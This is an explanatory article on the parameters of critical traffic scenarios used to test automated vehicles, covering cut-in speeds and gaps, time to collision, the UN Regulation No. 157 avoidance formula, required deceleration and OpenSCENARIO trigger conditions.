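# Parameters of critical traffic scenarios for testing automated vehicles: speeds, trigger distances, manoeuvre durations and road curvature

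## Traffic scenarios and their parameters

A critical traffic scenario is an event, usually lasting seconds, in which a collision is likely unless someone reacts in time. Engineers who develop automated vehicles, and the authorities who approve them, stage such events in simulators and on test tracks. For example, a car may cut in close ahead, brake hard, or change lane and reveal a queue. Testers describe each scenario with numerical parameters, such as the cars' speeds, the gap between them, when the manoeuvre starts, how long it lasts and how sharply the road bends. The parameter values largely determine whether a test is trivial, impossible to pass, or somewhere in between.

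### Why testers select events

Proving an automated car safe by driving it on public roads would take a very long distance, because danger is rare. Americans drive close to 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates the distance needed. If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that p is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. A car with exactly the human rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND work, highlights the 275 million figure. A single death raises the requirement to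 about 435 million miles.

At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. The required mileage looks less unrealistic now, since the figures on Waymo's public dashboard add up to about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. But Waymo gathered those miles carrying passengers after release, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked about proof before release. Serious events are also still rare. Waymo (2026) estimated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove without a driver in Atlanta. Nearly all the other miles give a tester little information about how the car copes with a short cut-in.

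In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged it uneconomical to validate higher levels of automation by distance driven and proposed deliberately varying the driving scenarios instead. However, testers can only select events that somebody has recorded or thought of. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on how to find events worth testing and lists completeness among the open problems.

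### What counts as a scenario

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. In a test, the car that carries the system is called the vehicle under test, or the "ego vehicle" in many papers. The stated conditions are the system's operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its designers intend it to drive. The domain limits the scenarios a tester has to consider, so a system that works only on motorways does not need to be tested at a roundabout.

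The word "scenario" has no single agreed definition. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2022) compares several. The most common one in this field comes from Ulbrich and co-workers, who define a scene as a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario as the development over time from one scene to the next. De Gelder and colleagues add that a scenario has at least two events, one that opens it and one that closes it, and that it includes the relevant surroundings. Which surroundings are relevant is a judgement, normally made from the position of the vehicle under test. For example, a lorry 300 m behind is not part of a cut-in scenario.

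### From words to numbers

ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, has conflicting requirements for how scenarios are described. Early in development, experts have to discuss hazards in ordinary language, but by the end, a simulator or test-track crew needs exact values and a machine-readable file. No single notation serves both purposes, so Menzel and colleagues proposed describing the same event at three levels. Their example is a car following a truck round a motorway bend, but a cut-in can be described in the same way.

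The **functional scenario** describes the event in words, for example, "On a straight motorway, a slower car from the next lane moves in close ahead of the automated car." The words should come from an agreed vocabulary so that "moves in" means the same thing to everyone who uses the scenario.

The **logical scenario** replaces the words with variables and gives each a range. For example, the automated car might drive at 60 to 130 km/h and the other car at 40 to 120 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 60 m between them, while the other car moves sideways at 0.5 to 2.0 m/s. Engineers can attach a probability distribution to each range and set constraints between variables. In this example, the car cutting in must be the slower of the two, or the gap never closes.

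The **concrete scenario** has one value for each variable:

- the vehicle under test drives at 100 km/h;
- the other car drives at 70 km/h and holds that speed;
- it moves sideways at 1 m/s;
- the gap is 15 m at the moment of lane intrusion;
- the road is straight and dry.

A tester can run a test only at this level, and must still specify what the vehicle under test is supposed to do. One logical scenario contains, in principle, an unlimited number of concrete scenarios. With steps of 10 km/h, 5 m and 0.5 m/s, the ranges above contain 2,112 combinations in which the other car is slower, and halving the steps raises this to 26,404. Some later work adds a fourth, "abstract" level between the verbal descriptions and the parameter ranges, which formalises the descriptions so that software can process them. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) sorts its survey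 by all four levels.

"Lane intrusion" needs a precise definition because the gap shrinks throughout the manoeuvre. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which contains the approval rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, defines it as the moment when the outside of the intruding car's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m past the lane marking. If that car is 1.8 m wide and starts from the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, its tyre has to move 0.9 m to reach the marking and another 0.3 m to reach the line, which takes 1.2 s at a lateral speed of 1 m/s. The automated car closes the gap by 8.33 m every second, so a gap of 15 m at lane intrusion was 25 m when the drift began. Two test reports may therefore describe the same cut-in, one giving the gap as 15 m and the other as 25 m.

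### Time to collision and time headway

A gap in metres means little without the speeds. Two measures turn it into seconds.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, that is, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or course:

TTC = gap / (speed of the vehicle under test − speed of the car ahead)

In the example, the closing speed is 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), so the TTC at lane intrusion is 15 m / 8.33 m/s = 1.8 s.

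Time headway is the gap divided by the speed of the following vehicle alone:

headway = gap / speed of the vehicle under test

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, that gives 15 / 27.8 = 0.54 s.

Headway and TTC can indicate very different levels of danger. If the other car also drove at 100 km/h, the headway would still be 0.54 s, but the TTC would be infinite because the gap would not be closing. Most drivers would still call the situation dangerous because the car ahead might brake. Headway reflects the time left to react if that happens, whereas TTC only measures how soon the cars would collide at their current speeds.

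### Initial state, event and surroundings

Most of the vocabulary for sorting parameters comes from PEGASUS, a government-funded German research project on testing automated driving on motorways. Its six-layer model sorts everything in a scenario by kind, whereas the three levels of Menzel and colleagues concern precision. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) traces its development from an earlier four-layer model. In the PEGASUS version, layer 1 is the road itself, layer 2 the signs, markings and barriers, layer 3 temporary changes such as roadworks, layer 4 the movable objects and what they do, layer 5 weather and light, and layer 6 digital information such as map data and radio messages. Scholtes and colleagues compare layers 1 to 3 to a game board and layer 4 to the players, with layers 5 and 6 influencing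 both. They also moved permanent signs and markings into layer 1 and kept layer 2 for roadside structures, so the meaning of "layer 2" varies between papers. The model is still in use, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) adds a seventh layer for the work that farm machines do to the ground they drive on.

A cut-in belongs almost entirely to layer 4, so a coarser division into the initial state, the event and the surroundings is more convenient for the parameters of a single event. A table in Annex 3 of the United Nations regulation divides them in nearly the same way, under the headings "initial condition", "vehicle motion" and "operating conditions".

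The regulation covers systems that, once the driver switches them on, keep the car in its lane and control its speed without further input. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions. An authority must approve the vehicle type under the regulation. The original text capped the speed at 60 km/h. The version in force since 4 January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, so it covers a cut-in at 100 km/h. A much broader set of rules, for automated driving systems in general, followed on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the new texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the date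 they take effect.

| Group | Parameter | Symbol or row in Annex 3 | Example cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Speed of the vehicle under test | Ve0 | 100 km/h |
| | Speed of the other car | Vo0 | 70 km/h |
| | Gap, front to rear | dx0 | 25 m when the drift begins, 15 m at lane intrusion |
| | Lateral offset, side to side | dy0 | 1.8 m when the drift begins |
| Event | Trigger | no row | the gap reaches 25 m |
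| | Lateral speed | Vy | 1 m/s |
| | Manoeuvre duration | no row | 3.6 s for the whole lane change |
| | Braking strength and how fast it builds up | Gx_max, dG/dt | none |
| Surroundings | Curvature | no row | zero |
| | Friction | roadway condition | dry road |
| | Light | lighting conditions | daylight |

It matters that the table has no rows for manoeuvre duration, trigger or road curvature. If the other car moves sideways at a constant speed, the distance and speed give the duration, so moving 3.6 m at 1 m/s takes 3.6 s. Real drivers ease into and out of a lane change, so a single lateral speed doesn't fully describe their motion. A calculation also doesn't need a trigger, the condition that starts the other car's manoeuvre, but on a test track a person or system has to decide when that car begins to steer. Curvature appears only in the text above the table, as an example of what testers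 could add for a particular operating environment.

### Choosing the parameters and choosing their values

Papers use "parameterisation" both for choosing the parameters that describe a scenario, such as a gap, two speeds and a lateral speed for a cut-in, and for choosing their values, such as a gap of 15 m. This causes confusion, and in 2025 Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein proposed in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing* to keep the word for the choice of parameters and to call the choice of values "value assignment". In their analogy, parameterisation defines a mathematical space and value assignment marks a point or a region in it.

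The distinction matters even in a simple cut-in. Suppose one team specifies the gap and tests 10 to 30 m, while another specifies the TTC and tests 1 to 3 s. At a closing speed of 30 km/h the two sets overlap heavily, since gaps of 10 to 30 m correspond to TTCs of 1.2 to 3.6 s. At 10 km/h the first team's gaps correspond to TTCs of 3.6 to 10.8 s, which are hardly a test, while the second team's TTCs correspond to gaps of 2.8 to 8.3 m. Yet both teams may report that they tested short cut-ins across a range of speeds.

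Glasmacher and colleagues measured a stronger version of this effect at a simulated crossroads, where another road user approached from the right. They described that road user in three ways: driving at constant speed, adjusting its speed up to a fixed point to force a collision, or adjusting it all the way. They ran eight versions of the system under test from the same initial conditions, for a total of 435,456 runs. The road user that adjusted up to a fixed point caused more crashes than the constant-speed one against systems without automatic emergency braking, and fewer against systems that had it. Adjusting all the way generally caused the most. Changing only the description can therefore increase crashes for one system and reduce them for another. These were simplified systems at one junction, and the size of the effect could well differ on a motorway.

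### What makes a scenario critical

Zhang and colleagues call a scenario critical if it carries a potential risk of harm that engineers need to examine and perhaps reduce. The definition does not depend on how often the scenario occurs. A lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade is rare, but it is not critical if it stays in its lane 200 m ahead at a steady speed, because the automated car does not have to react. A driver cutting into a short gap in heavy traffic is both common and critical. Frequency matters afterwards, in assessing the risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

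Annex 3 defines a critical scenario more narrowly, as one in which the automated vehicle "may not be able to avoid a collision", and covers three kinds: cut-in, cut-out (the car ahead leaves the lane) and deceleration of the car ahead. It puts the onset of danger at a TTC of 2 s for cut-ins and a headway of 2 s for cut-outs. The example cut-in, with a TTC of 1.8 s at lane intrusion, is just below the threshold. If the other car drove at 75 km/h instead of 70, the TTC would be 2.2 s and the same manoeuvre would not count as critical. Any such threshold is partly a convention, since nothing in the physics changes at 2 s.

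Whether a collision is avoidable also depends on who is driving. The regulation uses a reference driver model, which simulates a competent and careful human, to decide which collisions are avoidable. Its drafters expected automated systems to prevent some collisions that this human could not. In the example, a system that recognises the drift at once has 25 m in which to respond, while one that recognises it 2.5 seconds later has about 4 m.

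## Speeds and gaps

Whether 25 m or 4 m is enough room depends on how fast the gap closes and how hard the automated car can brake. If the car ahead holds its speed, a short calculation shows whether the gap is enough.

### The avoidance condition

The automated car only has to slow to the other car's speed before the gap closes, so the closing speed, Δv, is what matters. In the example, Δv is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. Suppose the brakes act after a delay τ and then slow the car at a constant rate a.

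- During the delay the closing speed does not change, so the gap shrinks by Δv × τ.
- Braking then brings the closing speed down to zero in Δv / a seconds. The average closing speed over that time is Δv / 2, so the gap shrinks by a further Δv² / (2a).

The cars do not touch if the gap at the start is larger than the two losses together:

gap > Δv × τ + Δv² / (2a)

In the example, a delay of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s² require a distance of 8.7 m, of which 2.9 m is for the delay and 5.8 m for the braking. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the braking distance and raises the total to 29 m.

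Brakes take time to build up pressure, and the formula can account for this by lengthening the delay. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, quote a draft European Commission rule for cut-ins that sets the delay to the reaction time plus half the time the brakes need to reach full force. It uses half because a car whose braking rises evenly over half a second loses as much speed as one that waits a quarter of a second and then brakes fully. In this example, the approximation overestimates the stopping distance by about 6 cm at 6 m/s², so it errs on the safe side. The final EU rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), remain in force with later changes.

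### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157

Dividing both sides of the condition by the closing speed turns the gap into a TTC:

TTC > Δv / (2a) + τ

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 of the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has exactly this form, with the TTC taken at lane intrusion:

TTC > Δv / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

When the inequality holds, the system must avoid the collision, provided that the car cutting in keeps a constant speed lower than that of the automated car and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before lane intrusion.

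In the example, the TTC threshold is 1.04 s, or 8.7 m, and the actual TTC is 1.8 s. The car starts to drift 1.2 s before it enters the lane, so the drift is visible for long enough unless something hides the car. At a lateral speed above about 1.7 m/s, it would be visible too briefly. The system therefore has to cope with this cut-in, and a collision is a failed test.

If the other car had arrived 8 m ahead, the paragraph would not apply, but the system would still have other duties. Paragraph 5.2.5.4 accepts that the system may not avoid every collision in such conditions, but forbids it to switch off or change its control strategy unreasonably. The general duty in paragraph 5.1.1 not to cause foreseeable and preventable collisions applies whatever the gap.

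The formula therefore sets a minimum, and apparently a low one. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024) compared several driver models in simulated cut-ins with gaps of up to 60 m, using code from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. A model based on paragraph 5.2.5.2 crashed in 14.9% of runs at speeds up to 60 km/h and in 20.8% at 70 to 130 km/h. A model that keeps a calculated safe distance crashed in 5.3% and 10.4% of runs, respectively. The regulation's model of a competent human driver crashed most often, in 25.5% and 26.9%. These percentages depend on the mix of cut-ins, which included some where braking could not prevent a crash, so only the differences between models mean much. Alms and colleagues concluded that even a simple real system could sometimes outperform the regulation, but could not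 tell whether the drafters had intended that.

The Joint Research Centre's own researchers have argued that requirements should come from a model that can reproduce the complexity of a traffic scenario, rather than rely on simple formulas. For such a model, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, recommend fuzzy logic, which grades danger by degrees.

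### Where 6 m/s², 0.35 s and 0.72 s come from

The paragraph does not explain its three numbers. Germany explained its cut-in proposals in a paper dated 10 February 2020, written for a session of the UN working party then negotiating the text (GlobalAutoRegs, *ALKS*, 2020). The terms of the formula were among the items still open at that session, according to the report on GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission's expert wanted the paragraph's parameters to agree with those in a draft appendix that Japan had presented (GlobalAutoRegs, 2020). In September 2020 the working party was considering a further proposal to clarify the meaning of "anticipated TTC" in the paragraph (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2020).

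The numbers look like the outcome of a negotiation, though some of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A modern car can brake at 8 m/s² or more on dry asphalt, so 6 m/s² leaves a margin for a damp road or worn tyres. A delay of 0.35 s is much shorter than a human driver needs, but it is reasonable for a computer, even including half the brake build-up time. A reaction time of 0.1 s and a build-up of 0.5 s would produce it. The EU draft apparently used the same two values, since they give 2.5 s for a car at 100 km/h meeting one at 5 km/h, which matches the highest threshold Elli and Weast report under that draft.

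The 0.72 s is harder to explain. It was already in the original text (copy in the legal database Lexploria), when these systems were limited to 60 km/h. Unlike the TTC threshold, it does not change with speed. During the 0.72 s in which the other car's drift is visible, the gap shrinks by 6 m in the example and by 18 m at a closing speed of 90 km/h.

### Equal TTC, unequal urgency

Solved for the braking rate, the avoidance condition gives the required deceleration, the constant braking that just avoids the collision:

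required deceleration = Δv² / (2 × (gap − Δv × τ)) = Δv / (2 × (TTC − τ))

In the example, a system that starts to brake 0.35 s after lane intrusion must brake at 2.9 m/s², which passengers would notice but hardly fear. If it starts after 0.75 s, the reaction time that Alms and colleagues set in some runs, it must brake at 4.0 m/s². The slow system at the end of the previous section, which starts to brake 2.5 s after the drift begins and 4 m short of the other car, would need 8.3 m/s².

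The right-hand form of the equation also shows that two events with the same TTC can differ greatly in urgency. With a TTC of 2 s and no delay, the required deceleration is 1.25 m/s² at a closing speed of 5 m/s, which is light braking, but 5 m/s² at 20 m/s, the value at which a collision risk becomes imminent under the UN regulation. The next table adds the delay of 0.35 s and compares the results with the thresholds in paragraph 5.2.5.2.

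| Closing speed | Gap at a TTC of 2 s | Deceleration needed at a TTC of 2 s | Threshold TTC in 5.2.5.2 | Threshold as a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 5.6 m | 0.8 m/s² | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 16.7 m | 2.5 m/s² | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 27.8 m | 4.2 m/s² | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |
| 70 km/h | 38.9 m | 5.9 m/s² | 1.97 s | 38.3 m |
| 90 km/h | 50.0 m | 7.6 m/s² | 2.43 s | 60.8 m |

Annex 3 sets the onset of danger at a fixed 2 s, which is very early at a closing speed of 10 km/h. At closing speeds above about 71 km/h it is too late, because paragraph 5.2.5.2 no longer covers the cut-in by then. This happens, for example, when a car pulls out at 50 km/h in front of one travelling at 130 km/h.

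Elli and Weast, who worked at Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, similarly criticised the EU draft's lane-change rule, which required a TTC of at least 4 s for the vehicle approaching from behind. An automated car travelling at 20 km/h, with traffic coming up at 50 km/h, would need a gap of 33 m, about a third of a typical city block. The required TTC would also be the same on ice as on dry asphalt.

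A threshold that rises with closing speed solves part of the problem, and some researchers use the one in paragraph 5.2.5.2 of the regulation. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) includes it among several measures of whether a car is too close to the one ahead, and counts any TTC below it as unsafe. This changes the threshold's meaning, because in the regulation it marks the limit of what a system must be able to handle. A car that regularly came near that limit would frighten its passengers.

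The regulation is much stricter when the automated car itself cuts in. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026), on public-road tests of assisted lane changes, gives the rule for such systems in UN Regulation No. 79. The rule adds the same two terms, with braking of only 3 m/s², to a distance that depends on the speed of the car changing lane. The paper takes the measurement when the car crosses the lane marking. UN Regulation No. 157 has a similar rule for ordinary lane changes, with braking of 3 m/s², a delay of 0.4 s if the system has already detected the approaching car for a second, and a margin of one second's travel at the automated car's speed. If the roles in the example were reversed, and the automated car pulled out at 70 km/h in front of a car doing 100 km/h, it would have to leave 3.3 + 11.6 + 19.4 = 34 m, compared with the 15 m that the human driver left.

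### When the car ahead brakes

When two cars drive 15 m apart, both at 100 km/h, the TTC is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the gap were 2 m. A system that used only TTC would therefore have no basis for leaving room in case the car ahead braked.

The condition for this case compares the places where the two cars come to rest. The automated car, at speed v, travels v × τ during its delay and then v² / (2b) while braking at a rate b. The car ahead, at speed V, travels V² / (2B) while braking at a rate B. The automated car needs a gap larger than the difference:

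gap > v × τ + v² / (2b) − V² / (2B)

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough to check for a collision when the automated car brakes no harder than the one ahead, since the gap is then smallest once both have stopped. If the automated car brakes harder, the cars can come closest while still moving, and the comparison may miss a collision.

With equal speeds and equal braking, the last two terms cancel, leaving gap > v × τ, so the time headway must be longer than the delay. At 100 km/h, a system with a delay of 0.35 s needs 9.7 m and one with a delay of 0.75 s needs 20.8 m, so a 15 m gap is enough only for the first. The required gap is sensitive to braking ability. If the car ahead brakes at 7.6 m/s² and the automated car can manage only 6 m/s², even the system with the 0.35 s delay needs 23.3 m.

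SUMO's default driver model uses this condition and assumes both cars brake at the same rate. Elli and Weast favour a more cautious version from Mobileye's RSS safety model, which assumes the following car may still be accelerating when the car ahead starts to brake. If the following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 0.75 s delay, the gap increases from 20.8 m to 28.5 m.

They also proposed keeping a TTC rule but letting its threshold vary with speed, as (v + V) / (2b) + τ, where v and V are the two cars' speeds, b is the braking deceleration and τ is the delay. With braking of 6 m/s² and no delay, the threshold is 4 s for two cars at 24 m/s and 0.8 s for two cars at 5 m/s. This rule has the same fault they had criticised in the draft, because the required gap is the threshold multiplied by the closing speed. When the closing speed is zero, the required gap is also zero, whatever the threshold.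 Only their distance formula solves this problem.

For ordinary following, UN Regulation No. 157 uses a minimum headway rather than TTC. For cars, the minimum rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h, and national traffic rules apply at higher speeds. Paragraph 5.2.5.1 requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and reduced the gap below the minimum.

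That exception matters if the car in the running example, which cuts in at 70 km/h, brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² from the moment it enters the lane. The automated car, with a delay of 0.35 s, would need a gap of 42.5 m instead of 8.7 m. Neither of the two specific paragraphs covers this case, because one assumes that the car cutting in keeps its speed and the other excludes gaps shortened by a cut-in. Only the general duty to avoid preventable collisions applies. The track tests in Annex 5 nevertheless include cutting-in vehicles that decelerate, so an authority has to decide for itself, case by case, which of those collisions the system should have prevented.

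### Required deceleration and the brake threat number

Required deceleration copes with both kinds of event. For a car ahead that brakes to a standstill, the stopping condition rearranges to

required deceleration = v² / (2 × (gap + V² / (2B) − v × τ))

If two cars are travelling 15 m apart at 100 km/h and the one ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the one behind must brake at 5.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s, or 6.6 m/s² after 0.75 s, to avoid a collision. Both values are high, even though the TTC was infinite a moment earlier. Unlike TTC, this calculation requires an assumed value for B.

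Under one of the two methods for grading test difficulty in the UN regulation's guidance, a collision is "avoidable" if braking at less than 5 m/s² prevents it, "difficult" if harder braking is needed, and "unavoidable" if 7.6 m/s² is not enough. The calculation includes the reference driver's delays, so the figures for the example do not translate directly into these classes. Authorities must test in the difficult and unavoidable ranges, where these exist. The two numbers the Commission's expert wanted to reconcile in 2020 still differ, with 6 m/s² in the paragraph on cut-ins and 7.6 m/s² in the guidance on test difficulty.

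The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the deceleration the car can achieve. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. In the example, with a delay of 0.75 s, it is 0.5 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s² and 0.99 on a slippery one that allows 4 m/s². The condition in paragraph 5.2.5.2 is equivalent to a brake threat number below 1 for a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and takes 0.35 s to do so. A given value means the same thing on different surfaces and in different vehicles, which helps testers. However, they need to know the available friction, which is hard to measure during a test and harder for the automated car to estimate.

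Both measures describe only braking. If a car cuts in a metre or two ahead, braking may not prevent a collision, and Elli and Weast point out that the sensible response is then to steer. They also object to starting the count only once the car is 30 cm inside the lane, because its sideways movement makes the cut-in evident well before that. In the example, a system that reacts when the drift starts, 25 m away, must brake at 1.6 m/s² after its 0.35 s delay, compared with 2.9 m/s² if it waits for lane intrusion. The regulation requires anticipatory behaviour towards vehicles cutting in, but only in general terms, without a number to test against.

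### Which speed to specify

A cut-in involves the speed of the automated car, the speed of the other car and the difference between them, and any two of these determine the third. If the other car keeps its speed after moving over, only the difference, of the three, affects urgency. Cut-ins at 50 and 20 km/h, at 100 and 70 km/h and at 130 and 100 km/h all have a closing speed of 30 km/h and need the same gap of 8.7 m.

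The absolute speeds begin to matter if the other car then brakes to a standstill. At a braking rate of 6 m/s², the gaps needed are 18 m, 43 m and 57 m. Absolute speeds also matter after a collision. With a delay of 1.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the automated car hits the other at a closing speed of about 23 km/h, both in the slowest of these cut-ins and in the example. But it is still travelling at 43 km/h in the slowest cut-in and 93 km/h in the example, where it has nearly five times as much kinetic energy to lose in any further collision, such as with a barrier or another vehicle.

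A test description that gives only the closing speed is therefore incomplete. Giving the two absolute speeds makes it complete, but they are inconvenient to vary. In the logical scenario of the previous section, with steps of 10 km/h, 28 of the 72 speed pairs have a zero or negative closing speed. Specifying the automated car's speed and the closing speed avoids these wasted combinations and lets the tester control urgency directly.

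### Gaps and closing speeds in real traffic

Drivers do not choose gaps and speeds independently. The largest set of observations on this point comes from 1,875 cars driven by Hyundai customers in the United States, which covered just over a million kilometres in 63,517 trips. In *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data*, Han, Karbowski and colleagues (2025) looked for moments when a car suddenly appeared ahead, either because it had cut in or because the customer had changed lane behind it. They identified these moments by finding gaps that dropped by more than the relative speed could explain, for example from 60 m to 20 m within a second at a closing speed of 5 m/s. On urban trips this happened about 0.9 times per kilometre, or roughly four times in a typical trip, and it became rarer as average speed rose.

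They then compared the gap at that moment with the closing speed and the speed of the customer's car. When the new car ahead was slower, the median gap increased with the speed of the customer's car and, within each speed range, with the closing speed. When the new car was faster, the gap showed no clear pattern. Drivers evidently allow for closing speed when they move over, and pay less attention to the gap when it is about to widen.

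Tests that draw each parameter independently from its own range combine short gaps with high closing speeds far more often than real drivers do. This is useful for finding out where a system fails, but it leads to overestimates of how often the system would fail on the road.

Events at higher closing speeds may be more urgent despite their longer gaps. If the gap grew in proportion to closing speed, the TTC would stay the same but the required deceleration would rise. To keep the required deceleration constant, the gap would have to grow with the square of the closing speed, even if braking began without delay. Han and colleagues describe the direction of the trend but do not fit a curve to it.

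For the riskiest tests in each speed range, they suggest using the low end of the gaps observed at a closing speed of 9 m/s, the highest they discuss. The example cut-in, at 8.33 m/s, is close to that speed. The data call for caution because the cars recorded one value per second, and at this closing speed the gap changes by more than 8 m between values, about as much as the entire threshold in paragraph 5.2.5.2. In addition, the low end they propose is the lower whisker of a box plot, which usually leaves out the most extreme observations, in this case the shortest gaps, which matter most for testing.

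## Trigger distances and trigger times

In a test, a trigger replaces the driver's choice of when to start a manoeuvre. It is usually a condition, and the other road user starts its manoeuvre as soon as the condition is met. In the running example, the other car begins to drift when the gap has shrunk to 25 m. Since the gap closes at 8.33 m/s, the tester could instead have set the trigger at a TTC of 3 s. The two triggers start the drift at the same moment only if the automated car drives at exactly 100 km/h.

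### Initial gap, lane intrusion and visibility

A trigger distance of 25 m is the gap at which the cut-in starts, which is different from the initial gap between the cars when the test begins. If they start 100 m apart, the gap takes 9 s to close to 25 m. Starting them 200 m apart would lengthen the test without making the cut-in harder, provided both cars hold their speeds.

The trigger also comes before lane intrusion. In the example, it comes 1.2 s before, and the gap shrinks from 25 m to 15 m during that time.

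How early sensors can detect a hazard depends on what blocks their view. On an open motorway, they can pick up the drift almost as soon as it starts, but a pedestrian who sets off behind a parked van is hidden at first. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), a simulation study, starts its pedestrians about 2 m from the kerb, so its timings are not directly comparable with those from studies in which pedestrians decide at the kerb. A pedestrian moving at 1.5 m/s covers those 2 m in 1.3 s, while a car at 60 km/h travels 22 m. With a trigger distance of 30 m, the car would be only 8 m away when the pedestrian reached the road.

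The similar term "triggering condition" has a different meaning in safety standards. Zhang and colleagues take it from ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any hardware or software fault. There it means a circumstance, such as glare from a low sun, that causes the automated system to respond wrongly. It does not refer to what starts a road user's manoeuvre.

### Triggers in OpenSCENARIO

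Simulators need triggers in machine-readable form. According to Glasmacher and colleagues, the most common standard for this is OpenSCENARIO XML, a file format from the industry standards body ASAM. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 1.4.0, on 19 May 2026.

According to ASAM's *Conditions and triggers*, a trigger in this format contains one or more groups of conditions and fires when every condition in at least one group is true. For example, a tester could start the cut-in when the gap is below 25 m and the automated car is doing more than 95 km/h, or after 30 s, whichever comes first. ASAM's *Class EntityCondition* lists 16 kinds of condition on road users, including distance, TTC, headway, speed and distance travelled. ASAM has deprecated one of these, which checks whether a road user has reached a given position, but testers can use the distance to a fixed point instead. Other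 conditions concern the whole simulation, such as the time elapsed or the state of a traffic light.

The format calculates TTC and headway in the usual way, as ASAM's *Class TimeToCollisionCondition* and *Class TimeHeadwayCondition* specify. A TTC trigger therefore responds to braking only as the braking car's speed changes, and never fires while the two vehicles are moving apart.

A setting called "freespace" also determines which two points the simulator measures a distance between. With the setting on, the simulator uses the nearest points of the boxes that enclose the vehicles, as ASAM's *Class RelativeDistanceCondition* specifies. With it off, the simulator uses the vehicles' reference points, which ASAM's guide to version 1.0.0 places under the middle of each car's rear axle. For two identical cars, one behind the other, the two distances differ by one car length. If the cars are 4.5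 m long and the setting is off, a cut-in that should start at a gap of 25 m starts at 20.5 m instead, and the gap at lane intrusion is 10.5 m. The required deceleration after a delay of 0.35 s rises from 2.9 to 4.6 m/s², although the trigger in both files is "25 m". ScenarioRunner runs such files in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but its *OpenSCENARIO Support* lists the setting as unsupported for one of the two distance conditions.

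Testers can also refine a condition with an edge or a delay. A condition with a rising edge is true only at the moment when its expression changes from false to true, and the first check always returns false. If the cars start 20 m apart, the expression "gap below 25 m" is already true and never changes, so the other car never cuts in. With a delay, the simulator uses the condition's value from a set time earlier. A delay of 0.5 s moves the start of the drift in the example from 25 m to 20.8 m. Unintended delays in simulators and track equipment shift the trigger in the same way, which makes tests harder to repeat.

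In all these cases the automated car may set off the trigger, but the system under test still controls the car's behaviour. GeoScenario, another scenario language, makes this an explicit rule in its *Scenario Orchestration*. Any road user can activate a trigger, but the automated car can never be its target, because the language treats the driving system as a black box that receives only a starting state and a mission.

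### A trigger at 30 m and a trigger at 2 s

If a pedestrian or a stopped car appears 30 m ahead in an automated car's path, the car will reach it in 3.6 s at a constant 30 km/h, 1.8 s at 60 km/h and 0.83 s at 130 km/h. The closing speed equals the car's speed, v, so if the car brakes immediately, the deceleration required to stop in time is v² / (2 × 30 m).

If the obstacle instead appears when the car is 2 s away, the distance is 2 s × v and the required deceleration is v / (2 × 2 s). The table gives both, with and without the 0.35 s delay.

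| Speed | 30 m trigger: time away | Deceleration, no delay | Deceleration, 0.35 s delay | 2 s trigger: distance away | Deceleration, no delay | Deceleration, 0.35 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3.6 s | 1.2 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 km/h | 1.8 s | 4.6 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 33.3 m | 4.2 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| 130 km/h | 0.83 s | 21.7 m/s² | 37.6 m/s² | 72.2 m | 9.0 m/s² | 10.9 m/s² |

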